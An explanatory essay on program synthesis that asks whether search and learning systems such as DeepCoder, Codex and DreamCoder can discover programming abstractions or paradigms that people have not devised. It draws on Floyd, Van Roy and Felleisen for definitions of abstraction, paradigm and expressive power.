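# Whether search and learning systems can discover programming abstractions humans have not devised

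## How computers search for and learn programs

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) traces the goal to 1945, when Alan Turing argued that programming need never become drudgery because the machine could take over any part of the work that had become mechanical. The first Fortran compiler, in the 1950s, was called an "automatic coding system". But a compiler applies rules in a set order to translate what a programmer has already worked out, while a synthesiser has to search for a program that nobody has given it. Solar-Lezama calls this the problem of invention, because the search may have to come up with a new algorithm.

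The question is whether systems that search for programs, or learn to write them, can also find programming abstractions that people have not devised. An abstraction is a named, parameterised pattern that replaces repeated structure in many programs. The question also covers paradigms, such as functional or logic programming, which are sets of language concepts that shape whole programs.

It is uncertain whether search and learning systems can find new abstractions at all, since a program that solves one task may contain nothing useful for others. It is also uncertain whether they could do so without human-written code to learn from. If a system did produce a candidate abstraction, it is unclear how people would judge whether it was new, whether they understood it and whether they could safely run it.

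### A language with three primitives

A program describes how to perform a computation, and it must be written in some language. Solar-Lezama points out that arithmetic is a narrow programming language, since numbers and the signs for plus, minus and times can express how to calculate a tip but not how to find the smallest number in a list. A language's built-in operations are its primitives, and every other program in the language combines them.

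A language of three primitives is small enough to search by hand. Each primitive takes a list of numbers and returns a list. `sort` puts the numbers in ascending order, `reverse` turns the list back to front, and `tail` drops the first number. A program is a sequence of primitives, which the computer applies from left to right. The program `sort, tail, reverse` removes the smallest number and lists the rest in descending order. Given [4, 1, 3], it produces [1, 3, 4], then [3, 4], then [4, 3].

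Someone who wants a program they have not written needs a specification, which can be a logical formula. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) uses sorting as an example: for any input list, there is an output list that is in order and is a permutation of the input. Such a formula covers every possible input but is hard to write. People more often supply a few examples, some tests, or a sentence of English. Examples are easy to write but leave a great deal open. Solar-Lezama gives the example factorial(6) = 720, which an enormous number of functions satisfy. Similarly, [4, 1, 3] → [4, 3] fits "drop the smallest and sort downwards", "delete the second number" and "keep only numbers above 2".

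The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate program and scores it. For the example just given, it would run each candidate on [4, 1, 3] and compare the output with [4, 3]. The evaluator is distinct from both the specification and what the person had in mind, and the search responds only to the score. A program that ignores its input and always returns [4, 3] would therefore get full marks.

The search space is the set of programs that a system can in principle propose. Researchers usually write it down as a grammar, a list of rules for how parts of a program may combine. *An Introduction to Herb.jl* (Hinnerichs, Gardos Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a grammar that builds expressions from x, 1, 2, addition and multiplication, and four input-output examples (0 → 1, 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7). A search through that space returns x + (1 + x).

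A narrow language makes some programs impossible to write. No combination of `sort`, `reverse` and `tail` will double a number, for example. A narrow language also excludes many wrong programs that would otherwise fit the examples. Of the 39 programs with three steps or fewer, only `sort, tail, reverse` turns [4, 1, 3] into [4, 3], so that one example is enough to identify it. Solar-Lezama reports the same effect in a somewhat richer list language, where the shortest program that matches a single example of a reversed list is the correct reversal program. Whoever chooses the primitives therefore determines part of the answer before the search begins.

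### How fast the space grows

With three primitives, there are 3 programs of one step, 9 of two steps and 27 of three, or 3^T programs of T steps in general. There are 59,049 programs of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A computer that tested a million programs a second would test all the twenty-step programs in just under an hour, but would take six and a half years to test all the thirty-step ones.

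Useful languages have more than three primitives. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) used a small list language of 34 functions, including minor operations such as "add one" that the larger functions take as arguments. They estimated that the language allowed about 2 million three-step programs and on the order of 10 billion five-step programs, so each additional step multiplied the number by roughly 70. Without a limit on length, the search space is infinite even with three primitives. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to set a maximum depth or size and ignore everything beyond it.

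### Four ways through

The simplest method is enumeration, which builds every program, shortest first, and runs each through the evaluator until one passes. Solar-Lezama describes a version that discards duplicates as it goes. Applying the primitives `sort`, `reverse` and `tail` to the input [4, 1, 3] gives [1, 3, 4], [3, 1, 4] and [1, 3]. Applying each primitive again gives nine two-step programs, but four of them produce a list the search already has. Sorting twice equals sorting once, reversing twice restores the input, and reversing before sorting makes no difference. The fourth is `tail, sort`, which gives the same [1, 3] as `tail` alone because those two numbers were already in order. The two programs differ on other lists, but the method compares programs only on the inputs in the specification. The search keeps the remaining five and builds 15 three-step programs from them instead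 of 27, among them `sort, tail, reverse`. Since short programs come first, the first to pass is also the shortest. Solar-Lezama says that even with very aggressive pruning, the method is hard to extend beyond a handful of terms.

Genetic programming breeds better programs from a random start instead of trying to cover the whole space. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes a system that creates a population of random programs, runs each one to get a fitness score, and picks parents with a bias towards the fitter. It makes children by mutation, which alters a random part of one parent, or by crossover, which joins parts of two, and then repeats the cycle. Suppose the evaluator awards a point for each number in the output that belongs there and one more for an exact match. Then `sort, tail, sort` returns [3, 4] and scores two, while `tail, tail, sort`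 returns [3] and scores one, so if the two are compared, the first becomes a parent. A mutation that swaps its last step for `reverse` yields the right program. Crossover could also produce it. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018) describes a form of crossover for programs stored as strings, in which two parents exchange everything after a randomly chosen point. If `sort, tail, sort` and `reverse, sort, reverse` exchange their last steps, one child is `sort, tail, reverse`. Both routes depend on partial credit, because an evaluator that returned only pass or fail would score the near miss no higher than nonsense. Because the process is random, it can never guarantee a result, though Poli and colleagues add that randomness lets it escape traps in which a deterministic method may get stuck.

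A trained neural network can help a search try likelier programs first. In DeepCoder, the network reads the input-output examples and estimates, for each of the 34 functions, the probability that the wanted program uses it. One version of the search starts with programs made from the few likeliest functions and adds the next likeliest whenever it fails, so a bad guess mostly just slows it down. In the three-primitive language, an example is the task [4, 1, 3] → [3, 4]. The output is shorter than the input, which suggests `tail`, and is in ascending order, which suggests `sort`, but nothing suggests `reverse`. Using only `tail` and `sort` reduces the number of two-step programs from nine to four, including the solution, `sort, tail`. The reduction is greater in larger languages. Balog and colleagues assume for simplicity that search time rises as C^T, for C functions and T steps. On that assumption,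 cutting 34 functions to 5 shrinks a five-step search from about 45 million units of work to 3,125. The network learned from programs generated by enumerating the language, so no human wrote its training examples. Humans did write the list of functions, which already included SORT, FILTER and MAP.

The remaining method is to have a language model propose the code. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and when the text is code, its predictions are programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that is now far surpassed but shows the method clearly. The user supplies the opening of a Python function with a description in English, and the model continues it. Asked to drop the smallest number and return the others from largest to smallest, such a model might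 write `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:-1]`, or, if the prompt allows only the three primitives, `sort, tail, reverse`. Such a continuation is probable because the training data held many programs that sort a list and cut off one end. The model does not work through the 39 candidates. Any one sample may be wrong, so it helps to draw many and let an evaluator choose. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, where a problem counted as solved if any sample passed its tests. On one of the harder problems, unscrambling a string, a single sample passed with a probability of 0.005, so a hundred independent samples would include a correct one about 39% of the time.

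These methods also combine. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, put a language model in the place of random mutation inside an evolutionary search.

### What human code supplies and what a reward adds

OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python filtered from 54 million public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT models of similar size without the additional training on code solved almost none of the 164 problems. GPT-J, a model developed outside OpenAI whose training text was 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%. The team was surprised to find that starting from a model already trained on ordinary prose made training faster but did not improve the result. Most of Codex's ability seems to have come from the code, including, presumably, the English comments in it.

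A model trained on such data learns what programmers tend to write next, including which library function suits which job, how people usually break a task into parts, and what they call the parts. This lets it propose a plausible program directly, even though the space of possible programs is far too large to enumerate. But its proposals cluster around what humans have already written, which limits its help in finding abstractions they have not devised. Training on human code also makes it hard to tell whether a model has discovered a solution or recalled it. Chen and colleagues wrote their test problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources.

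Reinforcement learning trains a network with scores, so nobody has to supply correct programs. Most of the training described so far has the network imitate programs, or features of programs, that a person or a generator has supplied. *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search* (2018) notes that machine-learning methods of its time often needed a large set of specifications paired with correct programs. In reinforcement learning, the network proposes a program, the evaluator scores it, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to a high score more probable. A network that makes three random picks from `sort`, `reverse` and `tail` produces `sort, tail, reverse` once in 27 attempts on average. If the reward for that success raises the probability of each of the three right choices from a third to a half, the next success takes eight attempts on average.

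Learning of this kind could in principle arrive at programs unlike any in the training data, because the score doesn't depend on how people write programs. But the network has nothing to learn from until it earns its first reward. If only one program of twenty steps earns a reward, a network choosing at random finds it once in 3.5 billion attempts. Starting from a language model trained on human code makes early rewards much more likely. Even the string problem on which Codex succeeded once in 200 samples would yield rewards regularly. However, the search then starts from human habits, and if the model gives a program almost no probability, it will almost never generate that program and earn the reward, however good the program is.

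A system that learns without human-written programs still relies on a good deal of human design. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists what a person has to specify before a genetic programming run: the variables and constants, the primitive functions, the fitness measure, the settings of the run, and the rule for stopping and picking a result. Reinforcement learning from a random start requires a person to specify much the same things.

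In their basic form, these methods do not change the language they search in. For example, `reverse, tail, reverse` drops the last number from a list. A programmer who kept needing this sequence would soon name it, but a search over the three primitives has to find it again each time a task needs it. Turning such a sequence into a new primitive requires a further procedure called library learning.

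## What counts as a programming abstraction or a paradigm

A programmer who gives `reverse, tail, reverse` the name `droplast` has made a very small abstraction. The program `sort, tail, reverse` is only a solution, since it does one job and makes no other program easier to write. A paradigm is larger than either. If the list language also let people store a value and change it later, they would write whole programs differently, because any step could then depend on what earlier steps had stored.

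An abstraction also has parameters, the gaps that each use fills differently. `droplast` has one, the list it works on. A more general abstraction, `fromend(p)`, could stand for `reverse, p, reverse`, where p is any program. Then `fromend(tail)` drops the last number and `fromend(tail, tail)` drops the last two. The textbook *Exploring Languages with Interpreters* defines procedural abstraction by its purpose, to separate what an action does from how the code does it. Someone who uses `fromend` only needs to know that p will work from the other end of the list.

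Real cases are often harder to classify as solutions or abstractions. Suppose a search finds a way to sort three numbers with one instruction fewer than anyone had managed. That is a solution, even if ten thousand programs call the improved routine, because those programs already called a sorting routine and only its implementation has changed. Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, is less clear. Floyd (1979), in his 1978 Turing Award lecture *The Paradigms of Programming*, calls it an instance of divide-and-conquer. A programmer can write divide-and-conquer as a function with four parameters: when a problem is small enough to solve directly, how to solve it then, how to split a larger one, and how to combine the answers. Merge sort is this function with the four parameters filled in for sorting. So a new algorithm may contain an abstraction that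 nobody has extracted yet.

The function `map` applies another function to every item in a list, so `map(double, [4, 1, 3])` gives `[8, 2, 6]`. It is an abstraction because it replaces a loop that appears in many programs. People associate `map` with functional programming, the paradigm in which programs are built from functions, but the concept underlying that paradigm is the more general one that a function can take another function as an argument. In a language that allows this, a programmer can define `map` in a couple of lines.

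### Design methods and sets of concepts

Floyd took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science and used it for methods of designing programs. One of his examples is dynamic programming, which solves a problem for all smaller inputs before solving it for the given input. In the early 1960s, most published algorithms for working out the grammatical structure of a text were slow and incorrect. John Cocke found a fast and simple one, apparently with little effort, by analysing every substring first. To find new paradigms, Floyd advised solving a hard problem, solving it again from scratch using only the insight from the first attempt, and then looking for a general rule that would have led directly to that solution. He thought there were a vast number of such rules. Cordell Green had found that it took over a hundred to generate simple searching and sorting algorithms mechanically,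 and Floyd guessed that most of them were paradigms programmers already knew.

In Floyd's terms, a language supports a paradigm if it makes the method convenient, and weakly supports it if the method is merely feasible. One example is a simulation of wolves and rabbits in which both new populations depend on both old ones. Beginners update the wolves first, then mistakenly compute the rabbits from the new number of wolves. Most languages of the time could not assign both values at once, so the programmer had to store one in a temporary variable. Another example is a program that reads lines of text and reprints them at thirty characters per line. The natural design is three coroutines, routines that pause and hand control to one another, but few languages offered them.

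Peter Van Roy's 2009 chapter *Programming Paradigms for Dummies* defines each paradigm by the set of concepts that make up a small core, or "kernel", language. His chart has 27 of these sets, with arrows showing which concept turns one paradigm into another. Functional and object-oriented programs look quite different, but the two paradigms often differ by a single concept. Java, Ruby and Python are virtually identical by this definition. Since n concepts give 2^n possible sets, ten concepts would give 1,024, though Van Roy expects most combinations to be useless.

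The two accounts differ on what would count as a discovery. Divide-and-conquer is a paradigm for Floyd but is not on Van Roy's chart, because a programmer can use it in almost any language without adding a concept. A machine could therefore find a new paradigm in Floyd's sense while writing ordinary Python.

Some language researchers would drop the word "paradigm". Krishnamurthi (2008), in *Teaching Programming Languages in a Post-Linnaean Age*, calls paradigms a moribund legacy that language designers ignore, and Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2019), in *Programming Paradigms and Beyond*, call the concept ill-defined. Harper (2017), in *What, if anything, is a programming paradigm?*, objects that it is hard to say what a paradigm is "or how we know we have a new one". He compares paradigms to zebras, whose stripes do not make the three striped species a single family, and would rather classify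 languages by their types. His is a serious objection to any claim that a machine has invented a paradigm. It counts more against Floyd than against Van Roy, whose classification includes a test for when a concept is new.

### Removing a construct by local rewriting

The test goes back to *On the expressive power of programming languages* (Felleisen, 1991), which compares a language with the same language plus one extra construct. Felleisen asked whether a translation could remove the construct from every program that uses it, while leaving all other constructs in place and producing a program that terminates exactly when the original does. Checking termination usually catches differences in results too, because a surrounding program can loop forever on one result and stop on another.

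The strict version, which Felleisen calls macro expressibility, also requires the translation to use the same template everywhere the construct occurs. If F is the construct, e1 to en are the pieces of program inside it, φ is the translation and A is the template, then φ(F(e1, …, en)) = A(φ(e1), …, φ(en)). A construct adds expressive power if no such template exists.

The loop `repeat s until e` does not add power to a language that already has `while`, because it can be rewritten as `s; while not e do s` without looking at the rest of the program. For example, `repeat x := 2*x until x > 100` becomes `x := 2*x; while not (x > 100) do x := 2*x`. If x starts at 3, both versions stop when it reaches 192.

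Assignment lets a program change the value of a variable. Adding it to a purely functional language changes which pieces of code are interchangeable. Without assignment, calling `f(0)` once is interchangeable with calling it twice and ignoring the first result, because either both versions finish with the same value or neither finishes. With assignment, a programmer can write an `f` that replaces itself on its first call with a function that never returns, so the version with one call finishes and the version with two does not.

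Felleisen proves that a construct cannot have a template if it lets a program give different results for two pieces of code that were previously interchangeable. Suppose assignment had a template. Applying it to the program that distinguishes one call from two would remove the assignments but leave the two pieces of code unchanged, since neither contains an assignment. The result would be a purely functional program that still distinguishes the two pieces, which is impossible because they are interchangeable in every purely functional program.

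Felleisen illustrated the practical effect with a function that handles transactions and counts them. With assignment, the function keeps a private counter and adds one to it each time. Without assignment, every caller has to pass in the current count, take back a pair containing the new count and the result, and pass the new count on. If the program calls the function in 200 places, all 200 have to change. Felleisen conjectured that programs in more expressive languages contain fewer of these repeated patterns if they use the extra constructs sensibly. He did not prove it, and he acknowledged that he had no good definition of "pattern" or "sensible".

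Felleisen proved that an operator for stopping a program from anywhere inside it adds expressive power to a functional language. Van Roy gives the related example of exceptions, which jump to an error-handling routine. Without them, every function has to return an error code and every caller has to check it. He treats the need for such pervasive changes as a sign that the language lacks a concept, and calls this rule the creative extension principle. It is about the closest thing in this literature to a method for discovering new concepts, since a person or a program could search code for the same bookkeeping repeated at every call.

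Felleisen's criterion alone does not identify paradigms. His base language can express an `if` that accepts only 1 and 0 as true and false, but not the Lisp version, in which 0 is false and every other value, including a function, is true. So the Lisp `if` adds expressive power, but hardly anyone would call it a paradigm. The result also depends on the base language. Felleisen shows that call-by-value functions, which evaluate their arguments before they run, add power to one small language but not to the same language with a command for evaluating two expressions in sequence.

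Garbage collection, which automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs, is hard to classify under any of these accounts. Without it, the parts of a program must agree on which of them frees each piece of data, which affects code throughout the program. But programmers write no code to invoke it, and on an idealised machine with unlimited memory a program would give the same results either way. By Felleisen's measure, it makes no difference to a language's expressiveness. It is better described as a service of the language's implementation that makes some paradigms far more practical.

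Backpropagation can belong at any of the three levels. It calculates how a neural network's error would change with each of its adjustable numbers, working backwards from the output. Code that does this for one network is a solution. A function `grad` that accepts any numerical program and returns its derivatives is an abstraction. Programming by writing only the outline of a program and using gradients to set the numbers inside it is arguably a paradigm. Whether `grad` adds expressive power depends on the base language. If programmers can redefine addition and multiplication to keep track of derivatives, a library may be enough, but otherwise they may have to rewrite every function involved, much as with the transaction counter.

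### The argument from universality

One could argue that no machine could discover a new paradigm because there are none left to discover. All general-purpose languages are Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation that a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, can carry out. Any program that uses a new construct therefore has an equivalent in an existing language, so no construct would count as new if it had to make a new computation possible.

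Michaelson (2020), in *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking*, comes close to this position. He argues that Turing-complete languages are interchangeable in principle, and that the familiar paradigms are traditions within a single one. He objects to comparing them to Kuhn's paradigms, which replace each other because the later one explains more. This objection is reasonable, since functional and object-oriented programming have coexisted for decades. But he is wrong to say that Turing-complete languages are equally expressive in Felleisen's terms. Felleisen devised his measure because the languages he was comparing were all universal, so he could not distinguish them by the functions they compute.

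The premise about what counts as new is weak. Universality guarantees that an equivalent program exists, but not that it is organised in the same way. For example, a programmer can always write an interpreter for the new language in the old one and feed it the new program as data. Felleisen notes that if such translations were allowed, a language that computes all computable functions could express any feature. *On the Expressive Power of User-Defined Effects* (2016) makes the same point about reductions to Turing machines, which are too crude to tell general-purpose languages apart.

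Floyd's practical example was MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections from a large set of independent rules. Because it consisted of rules, a companion program called TEIRESIAS could trace a bad diagnosis back to the rule responsible, and a doctor who was not a programmer could correct it. An ordinary tree of yes-or-no decisions could have given the same diagnoses, but it would not have made such corrections possible.

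Hillerström, Lindley and Longley (2020) point out in *Effects for Efficiency* that all languages compute the same functions when the inputs and outputs are plain data, such as numbers and strings. But when the input is itself a function that the program can only call, languages differ in what they can compute and how quickly. Suppose a program receives a yes-or-no test on n switches and has to count the settings that pass. If the test looks at every switch, trying each setting separately means looking at n switches 2^n times. Effect handlers, a construct that can pause a computation and resume it more than once, let the program share work between settings. For example, it can run the test up to the last switch, then continue from that point once with the switch on and once with it off.

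With 3 switches, that reduces the number of answers the program has to supply from 24 to 14, and with 20 switches, from about 21 million to 2.1 million. Hillerström and colleagues prove that no program in their base language can avoid the extra factor of n, and that adding mutable state doesn't help. A program that received the test in another form, such as text it could inspect, might escape the limit, but they regard that as changing the problem.

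### Whether a library can amount to a paradigm

Under Felleisen's criterion, a function that can be defined in the base language adds no expressive power, however useful it is, because a translator can replace its name with its definition wherever the name occurs. This is true of `droplast`, and of `map` in any language with recursion and functions as arguments. Library-learning systems such as DreamCoder add functions of this kind, so a learned library is not by itself a new paradigm. Van Roy applies the same standard in *Classification of the principal programming paradigms*. He counts a concept as new when local transformations cannot encode it, and he argues that libraries written to support a paradigm are not enough if the kernel language does not support it too.

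The best reply is that programmers have already used libraries to change how they organise whole programs. The transaction counter is a good example. In a purely functional language, a "step" can be a function that takes the current count and returns a new count and a result. A programmer can then define an ordinary function, `then(step, rest)`, which runs the step, gives its result to `rest` to get the next step, and passes the new count to that next step. Callers no longer handle the count themselves. Functional programmers call this kind of structure a monad, and Van Roy lists monads as a way of handling state in functional programming. A translator could expand away everything in the library, but programs written with it look quite different from programs written without it.

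Van Roy further supports the reply by noting that a function that returns other functions can do the work of a class in object-oriented programming. He also concedes that Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, can implement many paradigms almost natively. In *S-Expressiveness and the Abstractive Power of Programming Languages*, Shutt (1999) also found Felleisen's measure insufficient for comparing how well languages support abstraction, because it covers only what programs do when they run.

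The reply shows that a library can introduce a paradigm, but most libraries don't. A programmer can start using `map` inside one function without changing its callers. Using `then` means turning every function that touches the count into a step and rewriting whatever calls it, so the change spreads through the program even though a translator could remove each use of `then` locally. A learned library would count as a paradigm only if adopting it forced changes to spread in the same way, regardless of how many functions it has or how often programs call them.

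## How a system builds abstractions of its own

Library learning automates the step from `reverse, tail, reverse` to `droplast`. A procedure finds a pattern worth naming in programs that have already solved tasks and adds it to the language. Later searches can then use `droplast` as one step instead of three.

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, used this idea in the early 1990s, before the term existed. He gave each program in the population an extra part that he called an automatically defined function. In the list language, a program might define `f` as `reverse, tail, reverse` in the extra part and then use it in its main part, `f, f, sort`. Mutation and crossover alter both parts, so the function and the main part that calls it evolve together. In Koza's basic design, the user decides in advance how many functions a program has and how many arguments each takes. Each function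 also belongs to one program for one task, and the system does not carry it over to the next task.

Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from facts and examples, has a counterpart called predicate invention. Suppose a system is given everyone's mother and father and has to learn what a grandparent is. With only those two relations, it needs four rules, one for each combination, such as mother's father. If it introduces a new relation p that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs two rules to define p and one more to define a grandparent as a p of a p. People would call p "parent", but the system doesn't need that name. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) note in *DreamCoder* that both ideas resemble library learning.

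### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder starts from a base language and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200, and repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it takes a random batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them. A neural network guides the search, much as in DeepCoder, so that it tries the most probable programs first. The search stops when time runs out. For each task, the system keeps up to five working programs, favouring the most probable in the current language, which are usually the shortest.

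The abstraction phase looks for functions that would make those programs shorter and adds the best of these functions to the library. Later functions can call earlier ones, so the library grows in layers.

The dreaming phase trains the network. A couple of hundred tasks are too few for that, so DreamCoder makes up more. It assembles random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from the real tasks to get new input-output pairs. It then searches for the most probable program that fits each pair and trains the network to predict that program. Half of the training data comes from these dreams and half from tasks it solved while awake.

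Training the network on one preferred answer per task also helps the search avoid duplicates. For example, 1 + (1 + 1) and (1 + 1) + 1 have the same value, and adding zero to either changes nothing. When Ellis and colleagues sampled programs from a network with conventional training, 31.9% involved adding zero, compared with 2.5% with DreamCoder's training.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of the same work, explains why the system needs both a library and a network. If search time rises as C^T, where C is the number of functions and T is the number of steps, a library lowers T because one call replaces several, but each function it adds raises C. The network compensates by making most of the functions improbable for any given task.

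### What a new function costs

Because each addition makes the search wider, DreamCoder needs a way to decide which patterns deserve a name. It uses description length, the size of the library plus the size of the programs written with it. In the preprint's version, the abstraction phase looks for the library L that minimises

−log P[L] + Σ_(x in X) min_ρ ( −log P[x|ρ] − log P[ρ|L] )

X is the set of tasks, x is one task, and ρ is a program. The minimum runs over refactorings of the program that the wake phase found for x, which are other ways of writing it that do the same thing. P[L] is a prior probability that is higher for smaller libraries, so −log P[L] measures the size of the library. P[x|ρ] is 1 if ρ gives the right outputs for x and 0 if it doesn't, so its negative logarithm is 0 for any program that works. P[ρ|L] is the probability of producing ρ by picking functions at random from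 L, and its negative logarithm is the length of ρ when written with the functions in L.

The three-primitive list language shows the trade-off. If all functions are equally likely, choosing each step takes log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a three-step program takes 4.75 bits. Adding `droplast` makes four functions available and raises each step to 2 bits. `reverse, tail, reverse` can then be written as a single 2-bit step, but `sort, tail, reverse` grows from 4.75 bits to 6. In a collection of ten three-step programs, the total falls only if at least four are `reverse, tail, reverse`, even without counting the bits needed to define `droplast`.

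The 2021 version softens this penalty by fitting a weight to each function, so that a rarely used function takes up little of the probability. It also adds a fixed penalty for every weight, and it scores all the programs it has kept for a task instead of only the best one. The prior on the library is proportional to exp(−λ × total size), where total size is the sum of the sizes of all the functions in the library. A larger λ lowers the prior more for each symbol, so whoever chooses λ influences how readily the system creates new functions.

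### From two loops to `map`

Ellis and colleagues illustrate the abstraction phase with two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. With the variables renamed, the programs and the function that DreamCoder extracts from them are:

```
double     (Y (λ (go xs) (if (nil? xs) nil
              (cons (+ (car xs) (car xs)) (go (cdr xs))))))

decrement  (Y (λ (go xs) (if (nil? xs) nil
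              (cons (- (car xs) 1) (go (cdr xs))))))

map        (λ (f) (Y (λ (go xs) (if (nil? xs) nil
              (cons (f (car xs)) (go (cdr xs)))))))
```

The sign λ introduces a function's parameters (it is unrelated to the setting λ above), and `Y` lets a function call itself, here under the name `go`. `car` returns the first item of a list, `cdr` returns everything after it, `cons` puts an item at the front, and `nil` is the empty list. Both programs return an empty list if they receive one. Otherwise, they change the first item and put the result in front of whatever `go` returns for the rest.

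The loops differ only in what they do to the first item, but a search for repeated text would not find `map` in them. The parts that differ, `(+ (car xs) (car xs))` and `(- (car xs) 1)`, both refer to `xs`, which exists only inside the loop, so the system can't cut them out and pass them in as they are. It first has to rewrite the doubling step as a separate function, `(λ (z) (+ z z))`, applied to `(car xs)`. Then it can move that function outside the loop as an argument. Written out in full, the refactored program has 22 symbols where the original had 17, so the rewriting makes the program longer until the shared part has a name.

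DreamCoder finds such rewritings by running evaluation backwards. Evaluating a function call means replacing the parameters with the arguments, and the system looks for programs that would turn into the original after at most three such replacements. This example has about 10^14 rewritings. Listing them would take centuries, but many share parts, so DreamCoder can store them all in a graph with about a million nodes, which it can build in minutes.

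The saving is easy to count if every name, number and λ is one symbol and brackets are free:

| | Without `map` | With `map` |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 17 | 6 |
| Decrement | 16 | 6 |
| Definition of `map` | – | 17 |
| Total | 33 | 29 |

If doubling were the only task, defining `map` would lengthen the code from 17 symbols to 23. The second use makes the definition worthwhile, and a third program that squares every number would save another 11 symbols. In general, a definition of c symbols that saves s symbols per use shortens the code once the number of uses exceeds c/s, which here is 17/10.5, or about 1.6. DreamCoder's threshold depends on λ and on the weights, but there too a longer definition needs more uses or larger savings per use.

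### Sorting, drawing and physics

In the list-processing experiments, DreamCoder cycled through 109 training tasks and added around 20 functions to its library. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the items that pass a test. It used `filter` to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, then used that function to write one that finds the nth largest. Finally, it sorted a list by taking the nth largest number for each n. This solution has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

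The two times are not quite comparable. The ten minutes leave out the six rounds of learning that came first, and training in most domains took around a day on 20 to 100 processors. The 10^72 years is an estimate for one particular 32-call program, and a shorter program might sort with the same primitives. The gap between a day and 10^72 years is still large enough to conclude that the library let the system find a program that blind search would never have found.

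Ellis and colleagues had already given DreamCoder `map` and `fold` (which combines the items of a list into one result) for these tasks, along with arithmetic and a test for prime numbers, so the sorting result does not show that it invented list processing. The method it found is also familiar from introductory textbooks. It picks out the numbers one at a time in order of size, which is the idea behind selection sort.

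In other experiments, Ellis and colleagues tested whether the library caused the gains. DreamCoder solved nearly all of the held-out tasks in two domains, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers of blocks. Versions without the library or without the network never solved more than 60%. The team also tried adding whole solutions to the library instead of shared parts, but this did not solve more tasks than DreamCoder in any domain. They report that, within ten minutes, the system solved 3.7% of a set of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

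DreamCoder also learned some physics. Given numerical data from 60 laws and identities, and starting with `map`, `fold` and arithmetic, it solved 93.3% of them in the best of five runs and 84.3% on average. Along the way it built functions for adding vectors and taking inner products, then a general inverse-square function that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. The inverse-square function is more than a shortcut, because it captures something the two laws have in common.

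### Starting from 1959 Lisp

In the most demanding experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed `map` and `fold`. They kept twelve primitives that were present in some form in John McCarthy's 1959 version of Lisp: `if`, `=`, `>`, `+`, `-`, 0, 1, `cons`, `car`, `cdr`, `nil` and a test for the empty list. They also added `Y` for recursion. The system then had to solve 20 introductory programming tasks, such as finding the length of every list in a list of lists, or subtracting one list from another item by item. The team switched off the neural network because 20 tasks were too few to train it.

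After about five days on 64 processors, DreamCoder had solved all 20. Its library of 11 functions included `map`, `fold`, `length` and `zip`, which pairs up two lists. It learned `fold` first, then `unfold`, which does the reverse by building a list from a starting value. For example, folding [4, 1, 3] with addition gives 8, while unfolding from 1 by adding 1 until the value reaches 4 gives [1, 2, 3]. It then defined all its other recursive functions in terms of those two. Functional programmers already knew this approach as "origami programming", which makes the result relevant to whether independent learners would arrive at human abstractions.

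On the same tasks, an earlier system called EC2, which lacks DreamCoder's refactoring method, learned 14 functions that were less general than DreamCoder's and failed on the harder tasks that involve zipping lists together. The comparison suggests that rediscovering `fold` depended on recognizing shared structure in programs written differently, as well as on a good set of tasks and plenty of computing time.

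DreamCoder learned all this without any human-written programs, but people supplied much else. They chose the primitives, including recursion, without which no finite program built from the other primitives could process a list of arbitrary length. They gave the language a type system, which keeps the search from trying programs that, say, add a number to a list. They also chose the tasks, which Ellis and colleagues explain have to range from easy to hard, with the same abstractions useful throughout. A mixture of easy list problems and hard graph problems would not work, because functions learned on the lists would not help with the graphs.

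Ellis and colleagues would rather build in generally useful components and let learning do the rest than start from so little, noting that the Lisp run used about a year of processor time in total. They also say that learning a complete domain-specific language, a small language designed for one kind of problem, remains an open challenge. DreamCoder learns a library of functions, but their 2021 account says that such a language also needs things it doesn't learn, including data types, idioms and design patterns.

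Ellis and colleagues accurately describe their main results as rediscoveries, since experts already knew `filter`, `fold`, inner products and inverse-square laws. The drawing experiments came closest to an exception. Their library included routines that the team labelled "s-curve" and "arc" and described as possibly less interpretable, though useful for many pictures. Nobody tested whether these routines were new to people who write drawing programs, and even an unfamiliar curve would be a modest discovery. The system also inferred some odd text patterns, such as one behind strings like -00:16:05.9, but each pattern solves only a single task.

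The choice of tasks partly explains why the system found so little that was new. People worked out the useful abstractions for introductory programming exercises and exam-level physics long ago, so a system that compresses solutions well should find the same ones. The experiments are good evidence that compression can produce real abstractions from scratch, but little evidence of what it would produce in an area that people have not organised.

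### Better ways to compress

Later systems kept the description-length idea but implemented it differently. DreamCoder's method needs exponentially more computation as it considers deeper refactorings. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues presented in 2023, avoids building the huge set of refactorings. It starts with a pattern that is a single gap and fills it in piece by piece, checking how much the pattern could shorten the whole collection of programs. It abandons a partial pattern if even the best completion could not beat a pattern it has already found. This made Stitch thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase in its designers' tests.

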